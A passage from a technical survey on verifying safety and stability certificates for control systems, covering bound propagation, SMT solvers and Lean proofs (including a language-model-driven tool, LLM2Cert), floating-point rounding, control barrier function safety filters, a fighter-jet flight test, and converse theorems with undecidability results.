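| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

When both methods finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card, which processes many simplices at once. All six candidates passed the check on the whole state space.

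The table is strong evidence that the method works on larger networks, but weaker evidence about larger systems, since four of the six systems have two state variables, one has three and one has four. The same 64-64 architecture took from 1.66 seconds to 36 minutes, so the system can affect the running time more than the size of the network does. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their method with specialised methods for ReLU networks, because their networks use $\tanh$.

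The number of regions also depends on the margin. Most splitting happened where the condition or the value of $h$ was close to zero, and a coarse mesh was enough elsewhere. If a strict inequality holds with no margin at some point, splitting alone can never verify it, because the region around that point always stays inconclusive. Bound propagation would therefore have the same problem as dReal near the equilibrium of a Lyapunov function.

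### Proof assistants

The checkers described so far are large programs, and a bug in one could cause it to accept a false certificate. A proof assistant such as Lean reduces this risk because it accepts a theorem only after a small program, the kernel, has checked every step of an explicit proof. The proof can come from any source, including a language model, because the kernel rejects any wrong step.

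LLM2Cert combines Lean with SMT solvers. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the reported tests, proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. The program turns the conditions into separate statements and sends each one to the solvers or to Lean. Statements that the solvers cannot settle within 30 seconds also go to Lean. The language model writes the Lean proofs but cannot change the statements, and an audit rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra axioms. If a candidate fails, the language model receives the counterexample or the error messages and proposes another, up to five candidates in total.

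Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions for each type of certificate imply the property. These proofs guard against errors in the conditions themselves. For example, the barrier condition that Prajna and Jadbabaie published in 2004 was too weak, so even a perfect check of it could have accepted an unsafe system.

One of their examples shows how the parts work together. The model is

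$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x_1&=x_2+u_1,\\
\dot x_2&=-0.3x_1-0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2-0.1x_1^3+u_2,
\end{aligned}$$

and each control input must stay between $-1$ and 1. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around $(2,2)$. The language model proposed the controller $u_i=-x_i/(1+x_i^2)$ and a barrier that is, in this report's sign convention, $B=x_1^2+x_2^2-1$.

The solvers quickly confirmed the limits on the controller and the signs of $B$ on the starting and unsafe sets. The remaining condition, $\dot B<0$ where $B=0$, contains a cosine, which Z3 does not support. dReal supports cosines, but it needs finite bounds on the variables, and the domain was the whole plane. A third solver, cvc5, ran out of time.

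Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof, after error messages had led to corrections of a lemma name and its use. The argument is short. On the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$,

$$-\dot B=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{2x_i^2}{1+x_i^2}-\left(\tfrac75-\tfrac15x_1^2\right)x_1x_2+\tfrac25(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2.$$

Neither $x_1^2$ nor $x_2^2$ exceeds 1, so the two fractions in the sum add up to at least 1. The product $x_1x_2$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so the middle term is at least $-0.7$. The last term is never negative. Therefore $\dot B\le-0.3$.

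An engineer could also have improved the dReal query by restricting both variables to $[-1,1]$. This does not change the condition, which concerns only the unit circle, and with a margin of 0.3, dReal could not return "δ-sat" at the precision used. Some of Lean's advantage in these tests may therefore come from how the program formulated the solver queries.

### The LLM2Cert experiment

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 105 problems in stability, region of attraction, invariance and safety, and required the exact conditions in every one. Of these, 80 came from earlier publications, 11 extended such problems and 14 were new. LLM2Cert verified 81 problems with a limit of 40 minutes each, and needed no feedback for 63 of them. It verified 57 with only the SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean.

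For a direct comparison, each checker was run on the same statements for the 81 verified certificates. Each method's time is an average over the certificates it verified.

| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Non-polynomial systems (40) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 3.7 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 s |
| Both, as in LLM2Cert | 41 | 40 | 119 s |

The last row is complete by construction, because these are the certificates that the full system had verified. On polynomial systems, the solvers verified every certificate and were faster than Lean, but on non-polynomial systems Lean verified almost twice as many certificates as the solvers. Giving the solvers 15 minutes per statement instead of 30 seconds raised the number of certificates they verified from 58 to only 59.

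In the full system, the SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements, and Lean received the other 43. The final guarantee therefore still depends on the correctness of the solvers. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal as able to output proofs of its answers for a proof assistant to check, which could remove part of this dependence.

The language model relied heavily on Lean's error messages to repair proofs. In a separate test on 26 statements whose first proof had failed, it repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when the program sorted the messages and added relevant lemmas.

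LLM2Cert left 24 problems unsolved, and 19 of those runs timed out. It solved 66 of the 80 published problems but only eight of the 14 new ones, perhaps because the new ones have five to ten variables. The language model's training data may also have included published systems and their certificates. This could not make an accepted certificate wrong, but it could make the success rate too optimistic for new systems.

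### Relaxed and exact conditions compared

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools on the problems each one supports, 51 in total. Together, the tools verified 19 under their own conditions, but only 11 of those passed a second check under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51, including 23 that no earlier tool had verified, but missed two of the 19.

Four of the eight lost certificates, three from Fossil and one from the reinforcement-learning method, ended in "δ-sat". The reinforcement-learning method normally excludes a ball of radius about 0.05 around the equilibrium, but the exact conditions include it. The other four are the sum-of-squares certificates from the last section that did not pass the recheck. Some of the eight may well be valid but unproved, because "δ-sat" is inconclusive and Cao and colleagues treat unclear results from the optimiser the same way.

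The bound propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues verified four of the eight problems it could handle, and all four passed the second check. The method uses neither an excluded ball nor a tolerance $\delta$.

The comparison favours LLM2Cert in several ways. LLM2Cert's developers built the benchmark, chose the conditions and ran the competing tools, which usually need some tuning by an experienced user. The exact conditions also penalise tools designed for relaxed ones. But one developer, Alessandro Abate, co-authored three of the five earlier tools, so lack of familiarity is a less likely explanation for their low scores. The experiment is good evidence that relaxed conditions can hide unproved claims. It would take an independent test to show how large LLM2Cert's advantage is on other problems.

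### Rounding in the checker and in the controller

The proofs above are about real numbers, but computers work with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The difference matters when a program checks a certificate and when a neural controller runs on a physical system.

A checker can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true value. Szász and colleagues note that most verifiers for neural networks account for these errors. Vertovec and colleagues do not discuss rounding in their calculation, so their results hold only if rounding errors are smaller than the margins in their bounds.

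Careful rounding in the checker does not remove rounding errors in the controller. Szász and colleagues prove that a correct proof about the ideal network can still fail for the network that actually runs. In double precision, computing $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53}+1$ has too many digits to store, while subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so the same input can produce different outputs. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural network computations, lists other causes of these differences, such as software that merges several operations into one.

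Szász and colleagues also built malicious networks to exploit this gap, and the deployed networks violated the bounds from every verifier they tested. These were robustness tests like those used for image classifiers, not control problems. Because the networks were built to exploit the gap, the experiment shows that it can be arbitrarily large, but not that it is large in ordinary networks. The gap matters most when a controller comes from a supplier the user does not trust.

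A certificate's margin may be enough to absorb ordinary rounding errors. The certificate never has to run on the device, so only errors in the controller's output matter. In the linear pendulum model, an error $e$ in the torque adds $(x_1+2x_2)\,e$ to $\dot B$. On the boundary of the barrier, $|x_1+2x_2|$ is at most 2.83 and $\dot B=-2$, so the proof still holds for any torque error below about 0.7. Rounding errors in a small, well-behaved network are typically many orders of magnitude smaller.

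Such a bound is hard to prove for a particular network on particular hardware. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding in the running network, on five models. In single precision, the verifier could prove almost nothing for four of them. Even when the analysis used double precision, it lost most of its certificates on three. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding errors have known limits. That may suit small controllers better than large networks on graphics cards.

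Near an equilibrium there is no margin for even a tiny error. If the pendulum's torque can be wrong by $10^{-6}$, $V$ is guaranteed to decrease only where it exceeds $4\times10^{-12}$. The proof then shows that the pendulum comes within about $3\times10^{-6}$ of rest, but not that it converges exactly. An exact proof in Lean applies to the ideal controller, while the guarantee for the physical controller is much like that of a relaxed check, but with a much smaller ball.

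## How does the method design a controller?

In the pendulum example, the controller $u=-x_2$ was chosen before the certificate. This order fails when the controller is poor, because a closed loop without the desired property has no certificate. Žikelić and colleagues had this problem with random systems, where they found no certificates for poorly trained controllers until they let training adjust the controllers too.

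There are two ways to make the controller part of the search. *Joint synthesis* looks for a controller and a certificate for the resulting closed loop at the same time. The other way is to look for a *control certificate*, which proves that a suitable action exists at every state, and then compute the action while the system runs.

### Searching for both at once

Edwards and colleagues use one neural network for the controller and another for the certificate, so the search has two sets of parameters:

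$$\exists\,\theta_u,\theta_c\;\;\forall x\in X:\;\phi(x,\theta_u,\theta_c).$$

The controller's parameters $\theta_u$ affect the Lie derivative, because the motion of the closed loop depends on the controller. Training can therefore reduce a violation by changing the certificate, the controller or both. The SMT solver then checks the closed loop with the proposed controller fixed, as it would check any system without inputs.

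This was not reliable enough for tasks in which the system has to arrive somewhere. The Lie derivative multiplies the certificate's gradient by the motion, and both change during training. If an early candidate slopes the wrong way, training pushes the controller the wrong way too. Edwards and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that ignores the certificate:

$$L_u=\frac1N\sum_d\frac{d\cdot f(d)}{\|d\|\,\|f(d)\|}.$$

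Each sample state $d$ is a vector that points away from the origin, and $f(d)$ is the motion there. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is $-1$ if the system moves straight towards the origin and 1 if it moves straight away. For the linear pendulum at $(0,1)$, the motion is $(1,u)$, so a torque of 0 gives a cosine of 0 and a torque of $-1$ gives $-0.71$.

On the six benchmarks with a controller and a goal to reach, 96.7% of 60 runs succeeded with the term, in 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 80% in 10.6 seconds without it. These are small problems with two or three state variables, and the term assumes that the goal contains the origin. It may help less when the system has to take a long detour around an obstacle.

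### Proving that a suitable action exists

The linear pendulum with its motor follows $\dot x_1=x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_1+u$. If we leave $u$ open, the function $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$ changes at the rate

$$\dot V=p+q\,u,\qquad p=x_2^2-x_1^2,\qquad q=x_1+2x_2.$$

Where $q$ is not zero, a strong enough torque in the right direction makes $V$ fall. Where $q$ is zero, the torque has no effect on $V$'s rate of change, but $x_1=-2x_2$, so $p=-3x_2^2$, which is negative except at the equilibrium. At every state except the equilibrium, then, some torque makes $V$ fall, so $V$ is a *control Lyapunov function*. The energy-like function $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is not one, because its rate of change is $2x_2u$, which no torque can make negative when the velocity is zero. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* works through the same system with a slightly different quadratic.

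Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 how control Lyapunov functions relate to controllers. His theorem covers systems of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the control enters linearly. Such a system has a differentiable control Lyapunov function exactly when some controller stabilises it without jumps, except possibly at the equilibrium. Artstein's proof did not construct the controller. In 1989 Eduardo Sontag gave a formula for it, which for a single input is

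$$u=-\frac{p+\sqrt{p^2+q^4}}{q},$$

with $u=0$ where $q=0$. Substituting this into $\dot V$ gives $-\sqrt{p^2+q^4}$, which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. At the state $(0,1)$, the formula gives a torque of $-2.56$, while the damping controller $u=-x_2$ gives $-1$. Both stabilise the pendulum, so the formula's controller is valid but not necessarily economical.

Some systems have no differentiable control Lyapunov function even though they can reach their goal from anywhere. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that can roll and turn but cannot slide sideways. If the goal is directly to its side, the cart has to turn one way or the other first, and somewhere the controller must jump between these choices. Roger Brockett's theorem shows that no continuous controller can stabilise the cart. A search over smooth templates would therefore never find a control Lyapunov function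 for it.

### What each approach costs

A control certificate has to satisfy a formula with one more layer:

$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall x\;\;\exists u:\;\phi(x,u,\theta).$$

To reject a candidate, the checker has to find a state at which *every* action fails, whereas in joint synthesis it only has to find one at which the proposed controller fails. Edwards and colleagues chose joint synthesis because they expect SMT solvers to scale poorly on the longer formula needed to check every action, though they see no clear general advantage in either approach.

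The extra layer is unnecessary when the control enters linearly and the torque must stay between $-\bar u$ and $\bar u$. The torque that reduces $V$ fastest is then always at one of the limits, so the lowest possible $\dot V$ is $p-\bar u\,|q|$, and the checker only needs to confirm that this is negative at every state.

When the system is running, a jointly synthesised controller only has to be evaluated, whereas a control certificate requires a calculation at every moment to pick the action. But the proof for a jointly synthesised controller covers that controller alone. A control certificate works with any controller whose actions satisfy the inequality, so engineers can replace the controller without a new certificate. This makes control certificates useful for supervising a human operator or an unverified neural network.

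### The safety filter

Control barrier functions, which the last section introduced, play the same role for safety. By convention, such a function $h$ has $h\ge0$ on safe states, the opposite sign to barrier certificates. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, compare the idea to Sontag's extension of Lyapunov functions to systems with a control input. At every safe state, some available action must satisfy

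$$\dot h=\nabla h\cdot f(x)+\nabla h\cdot g(x)\,u\;\ge\;-\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma>0$ is a rate that the engineer chooses. The function may fall, but only ever more slowly as it approaches zero. It stays above $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts safe remains safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prefer this to the stricter condition $\dot h\ge0$, which restricts the system needlessly when it is far from danger. For a car, the stricter condition could forbid any approach to an obstacle, even from a kilometre away.

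A *safety filter* applies this inequality to actions that come from somewhere else. Given a proposed action $u_{\text{des}}$, it solves

$$\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f(x)+\nabla h\cdot g(x)\,u\ge-\gamma h,$$

together with any limits on $u$. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraints, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers can solve many times a second.

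Ames and colleagues add a control Lyapunov function to the same program. They make safety a hard constraint but allow violations of the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty. In their cruise control example, the car should drive at a set speed but must keep a minimum time gap to the car in front. When the car in front is slower than the set speed, the car cannot do both, so it slows down to keep the gap.

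### A braking car

Suppose a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is $d$, its speed is $v$, and the control $u$ is its braking deceleration, which is at most $a=5$ m/s². While the car is moving, $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=-u$.

Choosing $h=d$ doesn't work, even though the car is safe as long as the distance is not negative, because $\dot h=-v$ doesn't contain $u$. With $\gamma=1$ per second, the filter's condition is $v\le d$, and braking cannot affect whether it holds at that moment. At 20 m/s, the filter doesn't intervene until the car is 20 m away, but the car needs 40 m to stop. As soon as the distance drops below 20 m, no action satisfies the condition, so the program has no solution.

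A better choice subtracts the stopping distance at full braking:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad \dot h=-v+\frac{v}{a}\,u.$$

Braking now affects $\dot h$ directly, and the filter's condition becomes

$$u\ge a\left(1-\frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

At $v=20$ and $d=50$, the stopping distance is 40 m, so $h=10$. With $\gamma=1$, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s², but it does not change braking of 4 m/s². As $h$ falls towards zero, the required braking rises towards 5 m/s² but never exceeds it, so the brakes can always provide it.

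The rate $\gamma$ determines how early the filter acts. In the same situation, the filter requires braking of 3.75 m/s² at $\gamma=0.5$ and none yet at $\gamma=2$. All three settings are safe in the model, but a higher rate delays more of the braking until there is less room for error.

### Limits on the actuators

The proof for the car depends on the brakes reaching 5 m/s². Suppose a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, still has $h=0$ and counts as safe, but even at full braking it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

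Other constructions ignore the braking limit. One common remedy for $h=d$ is to apply the inequality twice. With $\gamma=1$, the first application requires $d-v\ge0$. Treating $d-v$ as the new barrier gives the condition $u\ge 2v-d$, which keeps the car safe if the brakes can be arbitrarily strong. At 20 m/s, however, this filter starts to brake only when the car is 40 m away, and it starts gently. A car limited to 5 m/s² needs full braking from that point to stop in time, so it will crash.

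In 2016 Ames and colleagues warned that their construction for such cases may fail when the input has limits, and called the design of barriers for this situation an open question. This is difficult because the barrier must exclude every state from which the available actions cannot prevent a later violation. In general, finding these states means solving a partial differential equation, which becomes impractical with many state variables. Progress has been easier for linear systems. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives linear programs that certify that the filter's constraints do not conflict anywhere in a region.

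Control Lyapunov functions can also fail when control inputs are limited. If the pendulum's torque cannot exceed 0.5, then at $x_1=0$ the controller can make $V$ decrease only if the speed is below 1. *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) mentions a version of Sontag's formula for bounded controls, but that version still needs a function that some action within the bounds can decrease. In joint synthesis, the loss can include a penalty for large control inputs. Edwards and colleagues point out that this is only a soft constraint, so a hard limit needs a separate check or a controller whose output cannot exceed it.

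Another way round the problem is to start from a backup manoeuvre that respects the limits. The method in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the trajectory the system would follow if it switched to the backup immediately. The current state counts as safe if this trajectory violates no limit and ends in a set where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. The value of $h$ is the smallest safety margin along the trajectory. For the car, with full braking as the backup, this gives exactly $d-v^2/(2a)$.

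### Safe controllers that perform poorly

A certificate proves only the property it was designed for. For example, a car that stays parked satisfies every condition for avoiding collisions. Edwards and colleagues look for any controller that meets the specification and do not guarantee it is optimal. In one comparison, their learned controller and a standard linear controller each led to a certificate in all ten runs, but this doesn't show which controller uses less energy or reaches the goal sooner.

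A safety filter can also stop a good controller from finishing its task. Suppose a robot moves in the plane with $\dot x=u$ and heads straight for a goal at the origin, so $u_{\text{des}}=-x$. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at $(2,0)$. If the robot starts at $(4,0)$, the filter slows it to a halt at $(3,0)$, because staying still is the safe action closest to moving left. A small sideways push would free the robot, because the obstacle curves away. If the obstacle were flat enough, the robot would slide back to the same point after every small push.

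The filter has then created a new stable equilibrium away from the goal, the problem named in the title of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020). *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also considers filtered systems that cycle forever or run off to infinity, even though the original controller would reach the goal from every state. The safety proof still holds in these cases because it doesn't require progress toward the goal. An engineer who needs the robot to arrive has to prove separately that the filtered system reaches the goal.

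The filter's actions may also be jerky. Ames and colleagues prove that the action from their combined program varies continuously with the state under certain conditions, but their proof doesn't cover programs with actuator limits.

### Use on real machines

Ames and colleagues report that quadratic programs based on control Lyapunov functions have run in real time on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars, at 200 to 1,000 updates a second. The examples with barriers in their 2016 paper, cruise control and lane keeping, are simulations.

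Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-based system on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. It does not solve a quadratic program. Instead, it mixes the pilot's command with the command of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda=1$ and the backup has full control, while far inside the set $\lambda$ is close to zero. The method doesn't need the gradient of $h$, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft model, but it can alter commands that were already safe. For the car at $h=10$ with $\beta=0.1$, it would raise the driver's braking from 4 to 4.4 m/s², whereas the quadratic program would leave it unchanged.

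The safety proof applies to a simplified model with eight state variables. The model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. The proof also assumes that the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely after the turn.

The team completed 14 test points over five flights, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the reported tests, the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of the restricted airspace. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Near the floor, the system intervened earlier than necessary.

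The aircraft exceeded its 4 g load limit by fractions of a g, although Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. The system kept the *commanded* load within the limit. In the model, the actual load follows the command without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. Singletary and colleagues say that these violations could be removed by adding a margin to the command, or by modeling the actuators in more detail and treating the load as a state to be kept safe. The tests are good evidence that the method can run on a full-scale jet with a pilot on board, but with only 14 test points, they are much weaker evidence about rare failures. The lead author also runs a company that develops such safety systems.

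## If a system is safe or stable, does a certificate exist, and will the search find it?

A search for a certificate can fail even when the system is safe or stable. There may be no certificate, the template may not contain one, or the algorithm may miss one that the template does contain. Running the algorithm again can help only in the last case.

### Every stable system has a Lyapunov function

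A theorem that a certificate exists whenever the property holds is called a *converse theorem*. José Luis Massera proved in 1949 that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function if the model's equations are continuously differentiable. Jaroslav Kurzweil showed in 1956 that continuity is enough, and that the Lyapunov function can have derivatives of every order.

One construction adds up a quantity along the whole future trajectory. For the damped linear pendulum, let

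$$V(x)=\int_0^\infty r(t)^2\,dt,$$

where $r(t)$ is the distance from rest at time $t$ after starting at $x$. As the pendulum moves, the stretch behind it drops out of the integral, so $V$ falls at the rate $r^2$. Working out the integral gives $V=\tfrac32x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$. Slower systems need a different integrand. For $\dot x=-x^3$ the integral of $x^2$ is infinite, but the integral of $x^4$ is $x^2/2$, which is a valid Lyapunov function. Massera proved a lemma that supplies a suitable integrand in general.

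This does not help much with the search. The construction requires every trajectory, and engineers use certificates to avoid computing trajectories.

The theorems also assume stability in the textbook sense, where small disturbances stay small. Convergence alone, which is how Edwards and colleagues define stability, is not enough. Suppose the states in a ring-shaped region approach the circle $r=1$ and rotate at the rate $\dot\theta=\sin^2(\theta/2)$. Every trajectory converges to the point on the circle at angle zero, but one that starts just past that point first travels all the way around. This system has no Lyapunov function, because the function would have to start close to zero and decrease along the trajectory, yet reach a fixed positive value on the far side of the circle.

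### A safe system may have no barrier certificate

Without damping, the linear pendulum follows $\dot x_1=x_2$ and $\dot x_2=-x_1$, and every state moves around a circle forever. A pendulum that starts in the unit disc never reaches 2 radians, so the system is safe, but no function $B$ meets the three barrier conditions.

To see why, suppose $B$ did. If $B$ were zero somewhere on a circle, it would be falling there, and after one lap it would have to return to zero from below, which the third condition forbids. So $B$ is not zero on any circle. But $B$ is negative on the circle of radius 1 and positive at the unsafe point $(2,0)$, so by continuity it is zero somewhere between $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. That point also lies on a circle, which is a contradiction.

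The result depends on the strict inequality. Under Prajna's alternative condition, which requires $\dot B\le0$ at every state, $B=x_1^2+x_2^2-2$ is a valid barrier for the undamped pendulum.

The strict condition fails here because it proves more than safety. On a closed and bounded boundary, a strict inequality holds with some margin, so the system would stay safe under any sufficiently small error in the model. The undamped pendulum does not, because any push in the direction of motion, however weak, adds energy on every cycle and eventually carries it past 2 radians.

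Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, turns this observation into a theorem. He calls a system *robustly safe* if, for some $\varepsilon>0$, it stays safe even when its velocity differs from the model by up to $\varepsilon$ at every moment. A robustly safe system has a barrier certificate under three further conditions:

- The model's equations are smooth.
- The starting and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges.
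- The set of safe states is bounded.

The proof uses the set of all states that the disturbed system can reach. An undisturbed trajectory crosses the edge of this set at most once, on its way in. The time left until the crossing is positive outside the set, negative inside, and falls at a rate of 1 along the trajectory. Smoothing this function gives a barrier.

Earlier converse theorems needed stronger assumptions. Prajna and Rantzer used a version of Slater's condition from optimisation, which requires some candidate to satisfy the inequalities with a margin. Wisniewski and Sloth assumed robustness, as Ratschan does, but covered only Morse–Smale systems, whose long-run behaviour consists of finitely many equilibria and cycles that persist under small changes to the model.

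Edwards and colleagues cite Ratschan and say that their form of barrier exists for any safe system, but elsewhere they say that they do not, in general, guarantee a certificate whenever the property holds. The two statements are consistent if "safe" in the first means robustly safe and Ratschan's other conditions also hold. Most of those conditions are easy to meet in their setting. Their starting and unsafe sets are closed and bounded, so in a safe system they cannot touch. Their domain is bounded, so the safe set is too if leaving the domain counts as unsafe. They allow equations that are not smooth, but the main gap is the lack of a robustness requirement, since the undamped pendulum is smooth and fits all their definitions. Without robustness, only the second statement is correct.

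For most physical systems this gap matters little, because an engineer should not rely on a system that the slightest error makes unsafe.

### A stable system may have no polynomial certificate

Converse theorems promise some function, but not one in the template. The system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo from the section on search,

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_1x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2,$$

is stable on the whole plane, yet no polynomial proves it. Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), shows this by comparing a candidate's value at two points.

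The equations have an explicit solution, and the trajectory that starts at $(k,k)$ passes through $(e^{k-1},1)$ at time $\ln k$. For $k=10$, this means that $x_1$ grows from 10 to about 8,100 while $x_2$ falls from 10 to 1. A Lyapunov function must have a larger value at the start than at the later point. If $V$ is a polynomial, $V(k,k)$ grows like a power of $k$, while $V(e^{k-1},1)$ grows like a power of $e^k$ and overtakes it. (If $V$ happens not to depend on $x_1$ when $x_2=1$, the same argument works at another value of $x_2$.)

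The function $V=\ln(1+x_1^2)+x_2^2$ avoids the problem because the logarithm cancels the exponential growth. Between the two points for $k=10$, it falls from 104.6 to 19. In general, writing $s=x_1^2/(1+x_1^2)$ gives

$$\dot V=-2\,(x_2^2-s\,x_2+s).$$

The number $s$ is at least 0 and less than 1. For $s>0$ the quadratic in the bracket has no real root, so $\dot V$ is negative. For $s=0$, $\dot V=-2x_2^2$, which is zero only at the origin.

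The trouble comes from states far from the equilibrium. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, note that the system still has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the origin. Fossil 2.0, which uses the system as its first benchmark, found a quadratic certificate in all ten runs on the ring between radius 0.01 and 1. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes Peet's more general result that a polynomial system has polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions if trajectories starting near the equilibrium converge to it exponentially fast. An engineer who only needs a certificate on a bounded region can therefore often keep the polynomial template.

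That remedy does not always work. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a system in two variables with no polynomial Lyapunov function on any region around the equilibrium, however small. Its equations are homogeneous cubics, meaning that every term has degree three. In polar coordinates they are

$$\dot r=r^3(-1+5\cos2\theta),\qquad \dot\theta=r^2.$$

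The state circles the origin while its distance from the origin alternately grows and shrinks. The distance grows by a factor of about 31 between the angles $-45^\circ$ and $45^\circ$, then shrinks by a factor of about 710 over the next quarter turn. The function $H=r^2e^{-5\sin2\theta}$ compensates for these swings exactly and falls at the rate $2r^2H$.

A polynomial cannot vary enough with the angle to do the same. Raising its degree allows steeper changes with the angle but also magnifies the effect of the changing distance in the same proportion. Liu and Fitzsimmons measure the relative change with angle, divided by the degree. One Fourier coefficient of this quantity is below 1 for every homogeneous polynomial that is positive away from the origin, whereas the Lyapunov condition requires at least 1.5. Applying the argument to the lowest-degree terms extends it to all polynomials and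 to all functions given by a convergent power series.

The example disproves Ahmadi's conjecture in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons's system does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials. A polynomial can also pass a check that excludes a small ball around the equilibrium, because polynomials can approximate $H$ and its gradient as closely as needed on the remaining ring. Like other relaxed checks, this one would not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself.

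Even when a polynomial certificate exists, the user may not know what degree to try. The system $\dot x_1=-2x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2=2x_1^2-x_2$, from a family studied in *Dissipation Bounds and Hardness in Globally Asymptotically Stable Quadratic Systems* (2026), is stable, but no quadratic satisfies the strict condition, even close to the origin. For the template $ax_1^2+bx_1x_2+cx_2^2$, the Lie derivative at states with $x_2=0$ is $2bx_1^3$, which is zero if $b=0$ and changes sign with $x_1$ otherwise. Degree four is always enough for the stable members of this family, but Ahmadi's 2011 paper shows that the required degree can be arbitrarily high even for cubic systems with two variables.

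### Why universal approximation is not enough

Large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a property called *universal approximation*. Since the converse theorems establish that there is a function to approximate, this property suggests that a neural template should always contain a certificate.

The argument requires a network that approximates the certificate's gradient as well as its values, because the certificate's conditions involve both. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x_1)$ to a Lyapunov function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10, which may reverse the sign of $\dot V$. Networks with smooth activation functions can approximate both the values and the gradient, so if the certificate satisfies the conditions with a margin, some large enough network does too.

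Near an equilibrium the margin shrinks to zero, so a fixed approximation error eventually exceeds it. Special architectures can help. Liu and Fitzsimmons mention one they developed for homogeneous Lyapunov functions, which has a universal approximation guarantee.

Universal approximation also doesn't establish how large the network must be or guarantee that training will find the right weights. Training can stall at poor weights because the loss is not convex, as described in the section on search.

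In the Fossil experiments, the search sometimes missed a certificate that its template contained. On eight of the 25 listed benchmarks, it found a certificate with some random seeds but not with others, and a single success proves that the template contains a certificate for that benchmark.

### No algorithm settles every case

An exact algorithm by Alfred Tarski can decide in finite time whether a polynomial template of fixed degree contains a strict Lyapunov function for a polynomial system near its equilibrium. Such algorithms become impractical beyond a few variables (see the section on search), and deciding whether the equilibrium is stable is even harder.

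Ahmadi proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for homogeneous cubic systems. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time, even if all the coefficients are small whole numbers. For example, if every term of a polynomial $p$ has degree four, the system $\dot x=-\nabla p(x)$ is cubic, and it is stable exactly when $p$ is positive everywhere except at the origin. Deciding whether $p$ has this property is already NP-hard.

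For other systems, no algorithm exists at all. In 2001 Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved this for *saturated linear systems*,

$$x_{t+1}=\sigma(Ax_t),$$

where $\sigma$ cuts off every component at $-1$ and 1. This is the form of a simple recurrent neural network, with weight matrix $A$, no external input and a piecewise linear activation. No program can take an arbitrary $A$ and always decide correctly whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Safety has the same problem. Researchers have built piecewise linear maps in two dimensions that simulate arbitrary computer programs, and whether one trajectory ever reaches a given region is then as undecidable as whether a program halts.

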